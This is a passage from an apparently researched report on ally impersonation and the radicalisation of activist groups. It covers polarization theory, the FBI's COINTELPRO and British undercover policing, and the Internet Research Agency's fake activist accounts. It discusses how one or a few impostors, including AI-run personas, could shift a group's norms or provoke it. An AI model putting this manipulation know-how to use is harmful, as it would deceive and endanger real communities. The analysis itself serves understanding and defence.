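In this explanation, unlike the others, the direction of the shift depends on outsiders. Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*, predicted that a group would become more cautious when confronted with risk-takers and more willing to take risks when confronted with cautious people. They predicted that a group placed between the two wouldn't polarize.

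Evidence is mixed on whether thinking about an opposing group makes a group more extreme. In a 1969 study by Willem Doise, students discussing their own school shifted further when they also had to estimate what a rival school thought of them. That result was only marginally significant, and the difference disappeared when the students later answered alone. In a more recent experiment, people discussed dilemmas about risk, such as what to advise an imaginary investor. Knowing another group's positions made no difference to how far they polarized, and they gave little thought to other groups unless prompted. But most groups don't define themselves by their investment advice, so opposing groups may matter more in politics.

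In two experiments, anonymity increased members' influence on each other in groups that started from a shared identity, but decreased it in groups whose identity had grown out of their members' individual contributions. An impostor might therefore have more success in a large anonymous forum for a cause than in a circle of friends who support it.

### How one impostor can change what looks typical

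Turner's theory includes a way to calculate which position is the most typical of a group:

meta-contrast ratio = (average distance from out-group positions) ÷ (average distance from other in-group members' positions)

The position with the highest ratio is the most typical of the group. A high ratio means that a position is far from the opponents' positions but close to those of the rest of the group.

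Suppose the in-group's three members stand at 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the out-group's members stand at −1, −2 and −3. The in-group member at 2 is 3, 4 and 5 points from the out-group's members, an average of 4, and 1 point from each of the other in-group members, which gives a ratio of 4. An impostor then joins the in-group at 3.

| Position | Ratio before | Ratio after the impostor joins |
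|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 | 3 ÷ 1.67 = 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 5 ÷ 1.5 = 3.33 | 5 ÷ 1 = 5 |

The most typical position has moved from 2 to 3, even though none of the real members has changed their mind and the group's average has risen only from 2 to 2.25. The member at 3, who used to look a little extreme, now seems to represent the group best, and the theory predicts that the others will move toward that position.

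The impostor has so much influence partly because the group is tiny. In a group of 30, with ten members at each position, it would take five impostors at 3 to make that position the most typical, since four would only make the ratios for 2 and 3 equal. Someone running AI personas could probably supply five without much trouble.

An impostor could also change which position is most typical by changing who the group compares itself with. Suppose the three original members start comparing themselves with the movement's moderate wing, whose members all stand at 0.5, instead of with their opponents. The ratios for positions 1, 2 and 3 become 0.33, 1.5 and 1.67, so 3 is the most typical even if the impostor doesn't count as a member. On this model, a persona that keeps complaining about lukewarm allies could both divide a movement and make part of it more extreme.

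The calculation assumes that members know where everyone stands, accept the impostor as one of them, and give a newcomer's position the same weight as a founder's. It also assumes that distances between positions mean the same thing all along the scale. The ratio shows only which position looks typical, so the prediction that people will move towards it needs separate evidence. The formula is undefined when all the members hold the same position, because it then divides by zero.

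Other researchers have built simulations on the same principle. Salzarulo (2006), in *A Continuous Opinion Dynamics Model Based on the Principle of Meta-Contrast*, found that simulated groups could end in extremism even when no agent started as an extremist, so a group that radicalises has not necessarily been infiltrated. *Stereotype bias* (2010) describes a function of Salzarulo's that improves on the simple ratio. With this function, two agents who see each other as different can come to see themselves as one group when a third, more distant agent appears. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) applies similar logic to online discussion by letting agents decide from the context whom to treat as similar. Like the earlier simulations, these are not direct evidence about people.

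### Discussions that don't polarize

In Colorado, David Schkade and colleagues had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex unions with others from their own city. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and disagreement within the groups shrank.

A Finnish experiment on immigration, which Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä published in 2015, had a different result. About 200 people who either favoured or opposed immigration discussed it in like-minded or mixed groups. They received background information, and trained moderators led the discussions under rules meant to keep them fair. The like-minded groups didn't polarize. Participants who had opposed immigration even became more tolerant of it after talking only to people who shared their view.

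That experiment can't show whether the moderators and rules made the difference, since all its groups had them. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund later had like-minded groups discuss the position of the Swedish language in Finland, some with such rules and some without. Groups without the rules became more extreme, and the rules reduced this effect.

This fits the explanations above fairly well, because background information gives people arguments their own side wouldn't have mentioned, and a good moderator draws out doubts members might otherwise keep to themselves. Most online groups have nothing like this, and their moderators usually remove spam and insults rather than ask for the other side's best argument. If a false ally became the moderator, it could also decide whose doubts the group heard.

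A group that doesn't lean either way at the start has no shared direction to move in. Lamm and colleagues conclude that discussion makes groups more extreme only when most members begin on the same side. A false ally could simply choose a group that already leans strongly. (Liu and colleagues' simulated groups did lean one way, so this can't explain why they didn't polarize.)

### What extreme tactics do to a movement's support

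A provocateur often wants a group to adopt tactics that will damage it, so outsiders' reactions matter as much as the group's own opinions. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff studied those reactions in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). In six experiments, participants learned about protesters who used either moderate tactics or more extreme ones, such as blocking highways or damaging property. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion.

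Participants supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme tactics. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less, largely regardless of their earlier views on it. They saw the tactics as immoral, felt less connected to the protesters, and identified less with the movement. Feinberg and colleagues call this a dilemma because extreme protest can also attract attention and pressure institutions.

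Violence may also help the other side. In a 2018 experiment, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg described clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the anti-racist protesters were violent, participants supported them less and the white nationalists more, which is the result a provocateur working for the white nationalists would have wanted.

Radicals can help the moderates in their own movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change. They described a moderate faction in the same words each time and varied the tactics and demands of a second faction. The moderates gained support when the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because they looked less radical by comparison. A second faction with radical demands but ordinary tactics didn't have this effect.

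These results are compatible, because the 2022 participants could see that the moderates and the radicals were separate organisations. If a provocateur persuades a moderate group to smash windows under its own name, the public has no better-behaved faction to compare it with, and the group will probably lose support. If the provocateur instead persuades a few of its more radical members to leave and smash windows under another name, the moderates may gain support. The experiments measured people's opinions soon after they read a description, so they didn't measure how long either effect would last or how police and politicians would respond.

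The average extremity of a group's views doesn't show whether a provocateur has succeeded. Suppose 20 activists each rate the acceptability of property damage at 3 out of 10. The average rises to 4.5 if all of them move to 4.5, but also if five move to 9 and the others stay at 3. In the first case, the group may never damage anything. In the second, five people might do so soon, and whether that hurts the movement depends partly on whether the public blames the other 15.

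A group's average extremity can also rise because moderate members leave. If three members score 1, 2 and 3 for extremity and the most moderate one quits, the average rises from 2 to 2.5 although nobody has changed their opinion. This would help a provocateur who wanted to shrink the group, but it would bring no recruits to one who needed them for an illegal act. Some of any rise might also have happened without a provocateur, since like-minded groups tend to become more extreme by talking among themselves.

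## Provocateurs in the archival record

Police forces and intelligence agencies have planted impostors in protest movements many times, and some of their files are now public. The files describe false allies working on real groups for months or years, which no experiment covered so far has studied. No ethics board would let researchers plant an impostor in a movement to see how much harm they could do. The files are a poor substitute for such an experiment, because the people who wrote them wanted to look successful and nobody tracked a similar group without an infiltrator.

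The best-known files concern COINTELPRO, a series of secret programmes that the FBI ran against American political groups from 1956 to 1971. A US Senate Select Committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the programmes, and its staff read more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents. According to its report, *COINTELPRO* (1976), the FBI approved 2,370 actions against targets that included the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, the Black Panther Party and Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a radical student organisation. About 28% of these actions aimed to set a group's members against each other or to turn possible allies into enemies.

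### Forged letters

The FBI often wrote to activists in the voice of someone on their side. When it feared an alliance between SDS and the Panthers, it sent Panther and student leaders a letter from an invented Black militant, who called for "an absolute break with any non-Black group". The supposed author complained that SDS members came from well-off families and gave Black people only lip service, complaints a real Panther might also have made.

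Another letter, supposedly from an SDS member, went to a Panther leader in New Jersey. It insulted him and mocked the Panthers for losing a feud with US, a rival Black nationalist organisation. In Chicago, the FBI anonymously warned the leader of a street gang that the Panthers planned to have him killed, in the stated hope that he would retaliate against them.

The false identities are very well documented because the FBI kept records of the letters. There is much less evidence of results. The committee's staff describe no outcome for any of these three letters, though they do list four assaults that FBI offices reported as results of their own actions.

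| Place | What the FBI did | What its office reported | Did someone pose as an ally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | Not described | Members of US broke into a Panther meeting and roughed up a woman | Unclear |
| San Diego | Sent the leader of US a critical article from the Panthers' newspaper | Members of US assaulted a man or woman selling the paper | Not as far as the account shows |
| San Diego | Gave police a tip that led to a raid on the Panthers' headquarters | Panthers beat the woman who had let the officers in | No |
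| New Haven | Had an informant in the group who took sides in an argument to raise the tension | Members hit each other | Yes |

Only the New Haven assault clearly involved a false ally, and the argument had started before the informant joined in. The San Diego office had an obvious reason to claim credit for violence between groups that were already feuding. Gary Marx (1979), in *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements*, quotes an FBI memo about a summer of fighting in the city that left two people dead and four wounded. According to the memo, no specific action could be credited with the overall situation, but "a substantial amount of unrest" was attributable to the programme.

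One office was a little more careful about claiming credit. It had written anonymously to the husband of an officer in a biracial civil rights group to confirm his suspicion that she was having affairs with Black members. The couple later separated, and the office reported that the letter was probably not the only cause but had "contributed very strongly". Even this claim is hard to check, because the husband was suspicious before the letter arrived.

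### Accusing loyal members of informing

The FBI also made loyal members look like informers, a technique known as the "snitch jacket". In San Diego, the FBI targeted a man who advised people about the military draft and who happened to be with two wanted men shortly before or during their arrests. A real informant remarked at a meeting that this was strange, and the group cut the man off completely. This is one of the clearer results in the files because the accusation was specific and the group's reaction matched the accusation.

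William Albertson had belonged to the Communist Party for almost thirty years when the FBI planted forged documents on him. One was a letter offering an FBI agent information in exchange for a "raise in expenses". As Marx recounts, the party expelled him, his friends shunned him, he couldn't find work, and his home burned after arson threats. The FBI later asked him to become a real informer, and he refused.

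The forgery very probably caused the expulsion, since the party threw him out as a "stool pigeon". In a memo, the FBI also claimed that the affair had crippled the New York party. That is harder to believe on the FBI's word alone, since the party was already weak and the FBI had stopped releasing the party's membership figures once they fell sharply.

The technique could have been fatal in groups known to have murdered informers. George Moore, who ran the FBI section responsible for Black organisations, told the Church Committee that he knew of no violence resulting from it. Asked whether this was luck or a lack of planning, he replied, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure." The committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) concluded that due process forbids such covert tactics even against groups suspected of violence.

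Agents can spread mistrust without posing as anyone else. Fourteen FBI offices once simultaneously interviewed contacts of the Revolutionary Union, a Maoist group, so that its supporters would think informants had reached its upper ranks.

### A Maoist group run by the FBI

The FBI also invented organisations, which it called "notionals". One was a Klan group that drew up to 250 members and was meant to compete with the United Klans of America. Another, the Committee for Expansion of Socialist Thought in America, existed only as a name on newsletters, which for at least two years criticised the Communist Party from what the FBI called the "Marxist right".

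The Ad Hoc Committee for a Marxist-Leninist Party attacked the same party from the left. The FBI's Chicago office created it in 1962, under a slightly different name, to exploit the split between Soviet and Chinese communism. Its bulletin called the Communist Party "revisionist" and "anti-revolutionary", and urged members to return to the principles of Lenin, Stalin and Mao. Its representatives encouraged members to defect and asked dissidents to spy on the party, supposedly to help build the new organisation. Declassified files identify the FBI agent behind it as Herbert Stallings and describe his knowledge of Marxism-Leninism as "broad and outstanding".

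The historian Aaron Leonard argues that activists wrongly trusted their political language to protect them because they assumed the FBI couldn't speak it. The FBI's Chicago office needed an unusually well-read agent to do so, but a language model can produce a passable Maoist polemic in seconds. Fluency is therefore now even weaker evidence that a stranger belongs to the movement.

The committee also gave informants a radical past. According to Leonard, it helped an informant named Don Wright join the Revolutionary Union in 1970. He became the Union's representative in talks about uniting with Black, Puerto Rican and Asian American organisations, and argued that a party combining them would be anti-revolutionary. The talks soon collapsed. The FBI clearly gained access to the negotiations, but it's less clear that Wright caused their failure, because small revolutionary groups with different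 constituencies already had many reasons to disagree.

The same caution applies to the breakup of SDS in 1969. FBI offices told informants at its convention to vote with one faction against another, and SDS then fell apart. One of the resulting groups became the Weathermen, who later carried out bombings. Real members had started the quarrel, and nobody can say whether the informants changed its outcome without knowing how many informants voted.

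### British officers among the activists

From 1968, undercover British police officers joined dozens of political groups, most of them on the left. Some officers had long sexual relationships with women who didn't know they were police, and some fathered children. In November 2015, London's Metropolitan Police apologised to seven women and called the relationships "abusive, deceitful, manipulative and wrong". In a later case, the police admitted that undercover officer Mark Kennedy's manager had known he was in such a relationship.

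These officers were false allies, but most of the documented harm came from surveillance and personal deception. The government set up the Undercover Policing Inquiry in 2015. In its 2023 interim report, which covers the years up to 1982, the inquiry concluded that the first undercover unit's results hadn't justified its methods. This is a serious finding about intrusion, but it doesn't show that the officers pushed the groups towards crime.

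The case for incitement is stronger with Kennedy, who spent seven years among environmental activists as "Mark Stone" until they exposed him in October 2010. He took part in preparations to occupy Ratcliffe-on-Soar power station and secretly recorded the activists. Prosecutors dropped the case against six of them after his role emerged. In July 2011, the Court of Appeal overturned the convictions of 20 others because the prosecution had withheld evidence, including his recordings. The judges said he had gone well beyond what his superiors had authorised and was "arguably" an agent provocateur. They didn't decide whether the activists would have planned the occupation without him, because they didn't need to.

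Taking part in a crime also differs from proposing it. Marx describes an FBI informant in the Klan who beat Black people with blackjacks and chairs and said he couldn't be both an angel and a good informant. He did terrible things to keep his cover, but the Klan didn't need him to suggest them.

### A false antifa account

On 31 May 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, a Twitter account claiming to be a national antifa organisation told its "comrades" to move into white residential areas and take what was theirs. Antifa is a loose movement of militant anti-fascists with no national leadership. Twitter suspended the account the next day and said it was linked to Identity Evropa, a white nationalist group. The public evidence for the link is mainly Twitter's statement, which carries some weight because the company could see account data that outsiders couldn't.

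The account had only a few hundred followers, and there is no public evidence that any of them acted on the post. But Donald Trump's eldest son showed it to his large Instagram following as proof of how dangerous antifa was. If the aim was to discredit the movement, the post could succeed without persuading a single member, because all it needed was for hostile outsiders to believe that a member had written it. A test of persuasion would have to treat this as a separate kind of harm, with a different audience. (The Internet Research Agency's false activists, by contrast, built up large followings among the people they imitated.)

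### How provocateurs work

Sociologists had largely ignored infiltrators before Gary Marx's 1974 article on the agent provocateur and the informant, which treated them as participants who can change a movement. According to a column in Inside Higher Ed, Marx analysed dozens of cases and found that the protest groups of the 1960s were easy to enter. They were decentralised, and their leaders and members came and went. Most had nothing to hide, and they rarely screened newcomers. Many online groups today are at least as easy to enter.

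Marx's later work helps explain what provocateurs do once they are inside a group. The Ad Hoc Committee outbid the moderates by presenting itself as more faithful to the cause than the existing leadership. This tactic makes an impostor hard to challenge, since a member who objects can look less committed. An impostor who doesn't care about the cause also has no reason to fear what radical tactics will do to it.

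Mistrust can keep spreading after the infiltrator has gone. Marx notes that once members believe there are informers among them, they can suspect anyone, and they use the accusation against each other in ordinary internal fights. They may also blame informers for failures that have other causes. An accurate warning about infiltrators could have some of the same effects.

Provocateurs also urge acts that discredit the group or give police a reason to arrest its members. These acts can reduce public support for a movement, as they did in the experiments on extreme tactics. In *Ironies of Social Control*, Marx uses the term "covert facilitation" for cases where disguised authorities deliberately encourage people to break the law. He cites one police manual that allowed officers to suggest the offence, to offer more than one chance to commit it, and to get close enough to the suspect to overcome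 any doubts about whether the officers could be trusted. The manual concerned police work in general, but an infiltrator in a protest group could follow the same steps.

Practical help may matter more than argument. Robert Hardy, an FBI informant, joined activists who raided a draft board office in Camden, New Jersey, in 1971. He later said, "I taught them everything they knew," including how to cut glass quietly and open filing cabinets without a key. The activists already opposed the draft, so he may have had almost no effect on their opinions despite his large influence on the raid.

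Members sometimes refuse to follow a provocateur. Waging Nonviolence's *How to counter the growing threat of agent provocateurs* (2021) recounts how the pacifist A. J. Muste discovered that someone was paying a man to urge striking workers towards violence. Muste exposed him, and the union stayed nonviolent and won the strike.

### A biased sample

Muste's provocateur is known because he failed, and others are known because they caused a scandal or appeared in court. *Notes On The Discovery, Collection, And Assessment Of Hidden And Dirty Data* (Marx, 1984) lists accidents and whistle-blowing among the ways such secrets come out. COINTELPRO ended under threat of exposure after burglars took files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania. Cases discovered in these ways are not a representative sample. The most skilful provocateurs may never be found, which would make provocateurs look clumsier than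 they are. Quiet infiltrators who achieved nothing also attract little attention, and their absence would make provocateurs look more effective.

An infiltrator's usual job may be only to take notes. In 2005 and 2006, an undercover agent for the Maryland State Police, known as "Lucy", attended meetings of anti-death-penalty activists. Her reports, which Inside Higher Ed quotes, describe leaflets, petitions and a table at a farmers' market.

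The Nation's *The Wonderful American World of Informers and Agents Provocateurs* gives rare figures from the journalist Trevor Aaronson. Of 508 defendants in US terrorism-related cases up to 2011, 158 faced charges after FBI stings, and 49 of those had joined plots led by an FBI operative. That is 31% of the sting defendants and just under 10% of all defendants. But Aaronson counted prosecutions, so the figures leave out every infiltration that led to no charges and can't show how often an infiltrator becomes a provocateur.

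### Would it have happened anyway?

Even a complete list of provocateurs wouldn't show how much effect they had. Suppose police infiltrate 100 groups and 30 of them turn to violence. If 25 would have done so without an infiltrator, the infiltrators account for five. Estimating that 25 would require a comparison with groups that weren't infiltrated but were equally prone to violence at the start. Such groups would be hard to find, because police tend to infiltrate the groups they already consider dangerous.

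Those groups usually face heavier policing as well. *The Invisibilities of Social Control* (Deflem, 1992) summarises Marx's argument that tougher enforcement can increase rule-breaking even when the police don't intend it. A group that becomes violent after raids and arrests may be reacting to them, and the provocateur at its meetings may have made little difference.

A case in Meridian, Mississippi, shows how hard it can be to judge whether provocateurs caused a crime. FBI agents were certain that two Klan members had been bombing churches and synagogues, but couldn't prove it. The FBI and local police helped pay two other Klansmen $36,500 to arrange for the suspects to bomb a Jewish businessman's home, where officers were waiting. One suspect died and the other was arrested. If the agents were right about the earlier bombings, the go-betweens mainly chose the time and place of a crime the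 suspects were already inclined to commit.

The go-betweens were also real Klansmen with a hidden loyalty, so "false ally" only partly fits them. Cunningham and Soto Carrión argue in *Infiltrators* that uncertain and duplicitous allegiances are common enough that researchers can't sort everyone cleanly into authorities and challengers.

Marx tried to judge the effects on whole movements. The Klan, the Communist Party and the Panthers declined or failed to reach their goals under FBI pressure, while the antiwar and moderate civil rights movements kept their strength until they had won their main demands. Marx thinks the radical groups would probably have failed anyway, though perhaps more slowly, so the contrast may not show that disruption works best against small, isolated groups. As a rough check, he points out that movements didn't suddenly become more effective between 1924 and 1936,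 when the FBI had stopped domestic intelligence work. He still thinks that agents were often decisive for particular people, groups and events. The evidence is also most reliable at that level, such as for an expulsion or a fight at a meeting, and much weaker for claims about the fate of whole movements.

### The "outside agitator"

The opposite mistake is to see provocateurs where there are mostly people with grievances. Officials have long blamed protests on "outside agitators", which suggests that local people would be content if strangers left them alone. In 1963, white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, complained that outsiders were partly directing the city's civil rights demonstrations. Martin Luther King Jr. replied from jail that he was in Birmingham because injustice was there.

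The FBI made this mistake while running its own impostors. J. Edgar Hoover, its director, was convinced that communists were behind the civil rights movement. When an investigation found no such link, he pressed a top assistant to keep looking, according to Marx. Marx also suggests that the FBI concentrated on leaders partly because it believed they caused unrest and partly because it could do little about social conditions.

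The same thing happened in 2020, when officials in Minnesota said, on the weekend of the false antifa post, that most of the people arrested in the unrest there were from other states. Jail records soon showed that most were Minnesotans. The false account probably made such claims easier to believe, so an impostor can provoke a movement and also help others dismiss it.

Investigators who prove that an account is fake learn who wrote its posts, but not why other people are angry. The FBI invented the Black militant in its letter, but some real Panthers may have had the same complaints about SDS. Investigators therefore need separate evidence of how many real members held a view before the impostor arrived and what changed afterwards.

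## The Internet Research Agency's false activists

Researchers know far more about the Internet Research Agency's false activists than about any police infiltrator. After suspending the accounts, Twitter kept their posts and later shared them, along with counts of each one's likes, retweets and replies. Two research teams also surveyed American Twitter users while the accounts were active, which let them check whether people's opinions had changed. According to *Black trolls matter* (Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues, 2022), more data is available about the agency's campaign than about any other English-language disinformation campaign on social media.

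The agency belonged to Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman close to Vladimir Putin. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, it worked at the Russian government's direction to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton. But most of its posts were about divisive subjects like race, immigration and guns, and it targeted Black Americans more than any other group. The agency cost about $1.25 million a month to run, but it spent only about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements in two years. Most of its output was ordinary posts under false names, including 10.4 million tweets.

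Facebook, Twitter and Google's parent company gave the Senate data on the accounts, which the security company New Knowledge analysed in *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*. Outside researchers have had much better access to Twitter's data than to the other companies', so most of the evidence below concerns Twitter, although the agency was also very active on Facebook and Instagram. Twitter has never explained in detail how it identified the accounts, and at least one name on its first list belonged to an American with no connection to the agency.

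### Playing a member on both sides

Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018), in *Acting the Part*, came across the accounts by accident. They had already studied how people on Twitter argued about shootings and the Black Lives Matter movement in 2016. When Twitter published its list of agency accounts, they recognised some of the names.

They went back to their data and mapped who had retweeted whom among 22,020 accounts. More than 90% of the accounts fell into two clusters with little contact between them, a left-leaning one that supported Black Lives Matter and a right-leaning one that opposed it. They found 29 well-connected agency accounts, 22 in the left-leaning cluster and 7 in the right-leaning one. The list was incomplete, so these numbers don't show which side the agency cared about more. The agency accounts' posts spread widely within their own cluster and very rarely reached the other.

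The accounts in the left-leaning cluster mostly posed as Black activists or local Black news outlets. Those in the other cluster posed as white conservatives from Texas and other southern states, or as conservative groups. Both groups posted a lot of harmless material. The supposed activists celebrated Black History Month, recommended music and shared appeals to find missing people, while the supposed conservatives honoured veterans and posted about Thanksgiving. Some of the false activists chatted with each other like friends. According to a biography on another of the agency's websites, one of them, "Crystal Johnson", had been an intern at a local NBC station before moving to Atlanta.

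The same accounts also posted slogans such as "all cops are bastards" with the Black Lives Matter hashtag, while real activists were trying to rebut the claim that their movement was against the police. The agency's conservative accounts told their readers that the movement was hateful and caused attacks on officers. Arif and colleagues describe the personas as harsh caricatures that may have drawn like-minded people closer and driven the other side further away. Like the false antifa account in 2020, they could alienate the other side without changing any activist's mind.

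One account shared clips that supposedly showed a New York police officer sexually assaulting a Black teenager. After other users debunked the story, the account's operator apologised and claimed to have been "furious and stoned". The story could have angered the movement's supporters at first, and its debunking could then have given the movement's critics a reason to dismiss other reports of police violence.

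These personas fooled people who knew the subject well. At least one of the researchers had retweeted them, as had Twitter's chief executive. Even with the list of suspended accounts, the researchers began to doubt that some of the left-leaning ones were fake, because they expressed values the researchers shared. This is only an anecdote about a small research team, but it suggests that knowing about impostors may not be enough to recognise one on your own side. Two of the false activists were among the ten most retweeted accounts in the left-leaning cluster. However, agency accounts received only 3.3% of the retweets on the map, and Arif and colleagues don't try to estimate their impact.

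### How the accounts joined a community

*Engaging with others* describes how the agency's political accounts changed their behaviour as they became established. At first, they often replied to prominent people in the community they wanted to join. Replies to users outside the agency made up about 15% of an average account's early tweets, but less than 5% by the time it had posted 1,000. The accounts then spent months gaining followers while posting a roughly equal mix of their own tweets and retweets of outside users.

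In the autumn of 2016, retweets rose to more than 90% of the false activists' output. By May 2017 they had retweeted over 100,000 outside accounts, most of them small accounts that shared the persona's politics. The agency was presumably trying to draw attention to real people who already said what it wanted said.

A retweet from a popular activist rewards someone with few followers and may encourage them to post more of the same. A false ally could therefore steer a movement by choosing which of its real members to reward. The study doesn't measure whether the people the agency retweeted became angrier or more active. Counting how many people retweeted the agency doesn't capture this kind of influence.

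### Who answered

In *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*, Freelon and Lokot (2020) checked whether the agency's impostors attracted mostly opponents looking for a fight. They collected 2,057,747 replies to the agency's accounts, grouped the people who replied by which accounts they usually answered, and found ten communities. Four were right-wing, one was left-wing, and one centred on Black activists. The others included a Russian-language community and one devoted to joke hashtags.

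They then randomly sampled 500 people from each community and estimated their politics from the well-known accounts they followed. On average, people who replied to the conservative personas leaned right, while those who replied to the left-wing and Black personas leaned left. So the agency's false allies seem to have talked mainly to people whose politics they imitated.

The method estimates people's ideology but not their race, so it can't show how many of the people replying to an account posing as a Black activist were Black. An average can also hide a minority of hostile replies, and Freelon and Lokot had to drop about a quarter of their sample because those users followed nobody the method could use.

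### What 5.2 million tweets show

Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues used a fuller version of Twitter's data that included account names. After removing the agency's retweets of other people, they analysed 5,202,233 tweets. Earlier researchers had put all the left-wing personas in one category of 218 accounts. For this study, three people independently read each account's name, description and five of its tweets. An account was classed as posing as a Black activist if at least two of the three readers agreed, which gave 107 accounts.

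These accounts got more reactions per tweet than any other type. Of their tweets, 73.1% got at least one retweet and 42.9% got at least one reply. Every other type got retweets on fewer than half of its tweets, and about 80% of all the agency's tweets got none. The table compares the three political types.

| Accounts posing as | Accounts | Likes, retweets and replies | Retweets from the agency itself | Replies from the agency itself |
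|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | About 400 | 25.0 million | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| Black activists | 107 | 22.7 million | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Other left-wing Americans | 111 | 4.6 million | 0.08% | 0.07% |

The accounts posing as Black activists received almost as many reactions as those posing as conservatives, though they posted only a little over a third as many tweets.

Some of this difference could come from having more followers or posting more pictures. Freelon and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for these and several other features. Its coefficients imply that a tweet from a supposed Black activist would get about 2.1 times as many retweets as a similar one from another left-wing persona, and 3.0 times as many as one from a conservative persona. It would get only about 1.2 and 1.3 times as many replies, respectively.

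Factors other than the false identity may have contributed to this result. The Black personas wrote about different subjects, including police violence, and people might have shared those posts whoever wrote them. A few very popular accounts could also have produced much of the result. To isolate the effect of the identity, researchers would need to compare the same posts from accounts that claimed different identities, as Munger did with rebukes on Twitter.

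The last two columns of the table bear on whether the agency was retweeting itself to look popular. It clearly did so for its accounts that spread invented news stories, which got 73% of their retweets from the agency. But for all three political types, the agency produced far less than 1% of the retweets. Freelon and colleagues couldn't check the likes in the same way, and somebody else's fake accounts may have produced some of the reactions.

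### Why a retweet doesn't show a changed mind

Even if every reaction came from a real person, we wouldn't know who those people were. Freelon and colleagues stress that their results don't show that Black people were especially likely to respond to the false Black activists. White liberals may have supplied many of the retweets, and some replies may have been insults. This matters for ally impersonation because only some of the people who reacted belonged to the group that the accounts claimed to represent.

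A reaction also doesn't show that the tweet affected the person's opinion. Suppose 1,000 people who are already furious with the police retweet a post about police violence, and none of them becomes any angrier. By the usual counts, that post is a great success. Another post that gets no reactions but persuades three organisers that their colleagues have sold out is counted as a failure, although it may do the movement more harm. The 73.1% figure is even less informative about influence, because a tweet with one retweet counts the same as one with 10,000.

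A retweet can matter even if it doesn't change the person who sends it, because it puts the post in front of other people. By election day in 2016, 75–80% of the agency's tweets that appeared in people's timelines had arrived through retweets by accounts those people had chosen to follow. The false activists may therefore have benefited from readers' trust in real allies, which is hard to detect by looking only at the false activists' own followers.

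### Two rallies on one street

On 21 May 2016, two Facebook pages run by the agency drew opposing groups to the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. Heart of Texas invited demonstrators to "Stop Islamification of Texas". United Muslims of America advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time, and its supporters stood across the street, the Dallas Observer reports. The encounter grew into a confrontation with verbal attacks, according to the Texas Tribune. The public learned who was behind it only in late 2017, when members of Congress released information about Russian activity on Facebook. The Senate committee later used the clash to illustrate the continuing danger of such campaigns, according to Gillman's *Russian trolls orchestrated 2016 clash at Houston Islamic center*.

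This is one of the clearest cases in which online impostors brought real people into conflict. The agency gave people an occasion to protest, with opponents across the road, but it probably didn't change many minds. People who turn up to "stop Islamification" are unlikely to have been neutral about Islam beforehand, and a survey of their opinions before and after the protest might have found no change.

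It's harder to say how much difference the agency made, because some of the demonstrators might have joined another protest that month anyway. The Houston protest is also famous because the plan worked, much as the best-known police provocateurs are the ones who caused a scandal. To judge how good the agency was at drawing people to protests, we'd need to know how many of its events attracted nobody.

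The agency did get people to act in other ways. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that it had persuaded some Black Americans to sign petitions, give out personal information and teach self-defence classes. Its employees, posing as American activists, also got help from the Trump campaign with promoting and organising rallies. Arif and colleagues found the false Black activists advertising a march and asking for volunteers to help organise events. Teaching a class takes more effort than clicking a button, but none of this shows that the people involved changed their opinions.

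### Two surveys that found no effect

Two studies looked directly for changes in people's opinions: *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) and *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). Both surveyed the same people more than once and used Twitter data to work out who had come into contact with the agency.

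| | Bail and colleagues | Eady and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,239 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week | 1,496 Twitter users |
| Period | October to November 2017 | April to November 2016 |
| Contact with the agency | Liking, retweeting or following its accounts, or having a friend who mentioned them | Having its tweets in one's timeline |
| Outcomes | Feelings about the other party (two measures), ideology (two measures), number of political accounts followed, share of those on one's own side | Opinions on eight issues, ideology, perceived distance between Trump and Clinton, vote |
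| Result | No significant effect | No meaningful relationship |

Bail and colleagues' result is less reassuring than their sample size suggests. About 19% of participants had contact with the agency at some point, but to see a change, the researchers needed people whose first contact came between the two surveys. Only 44 people met that condition, compared with 1,106 who had had no contact by then. A simple comparison of these two groups has a margin of error of about ±0.3 standard deviations. The researchers' statistical method may narrow this somewhat, but the study could still have missed an effect much larger than political advertising usually has.

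They also ran a longer comparison, from February 2016 to April 2018, which included 213 people who had contact with the agency. It found no effect either, but the only outcome available for the whole period was where people placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. That scale doesn't measure whether someone who stayed "very liberal" fell out with other liberals.

Eady and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they covered the election campaign itself and could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of their 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarization. They estimate that contact with the agency lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. The estimate is very close to zero, and the agency was hoping for a rise. They also found no significant relationship when they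 used a measure of voting that counted people who abstained or chose a third party.

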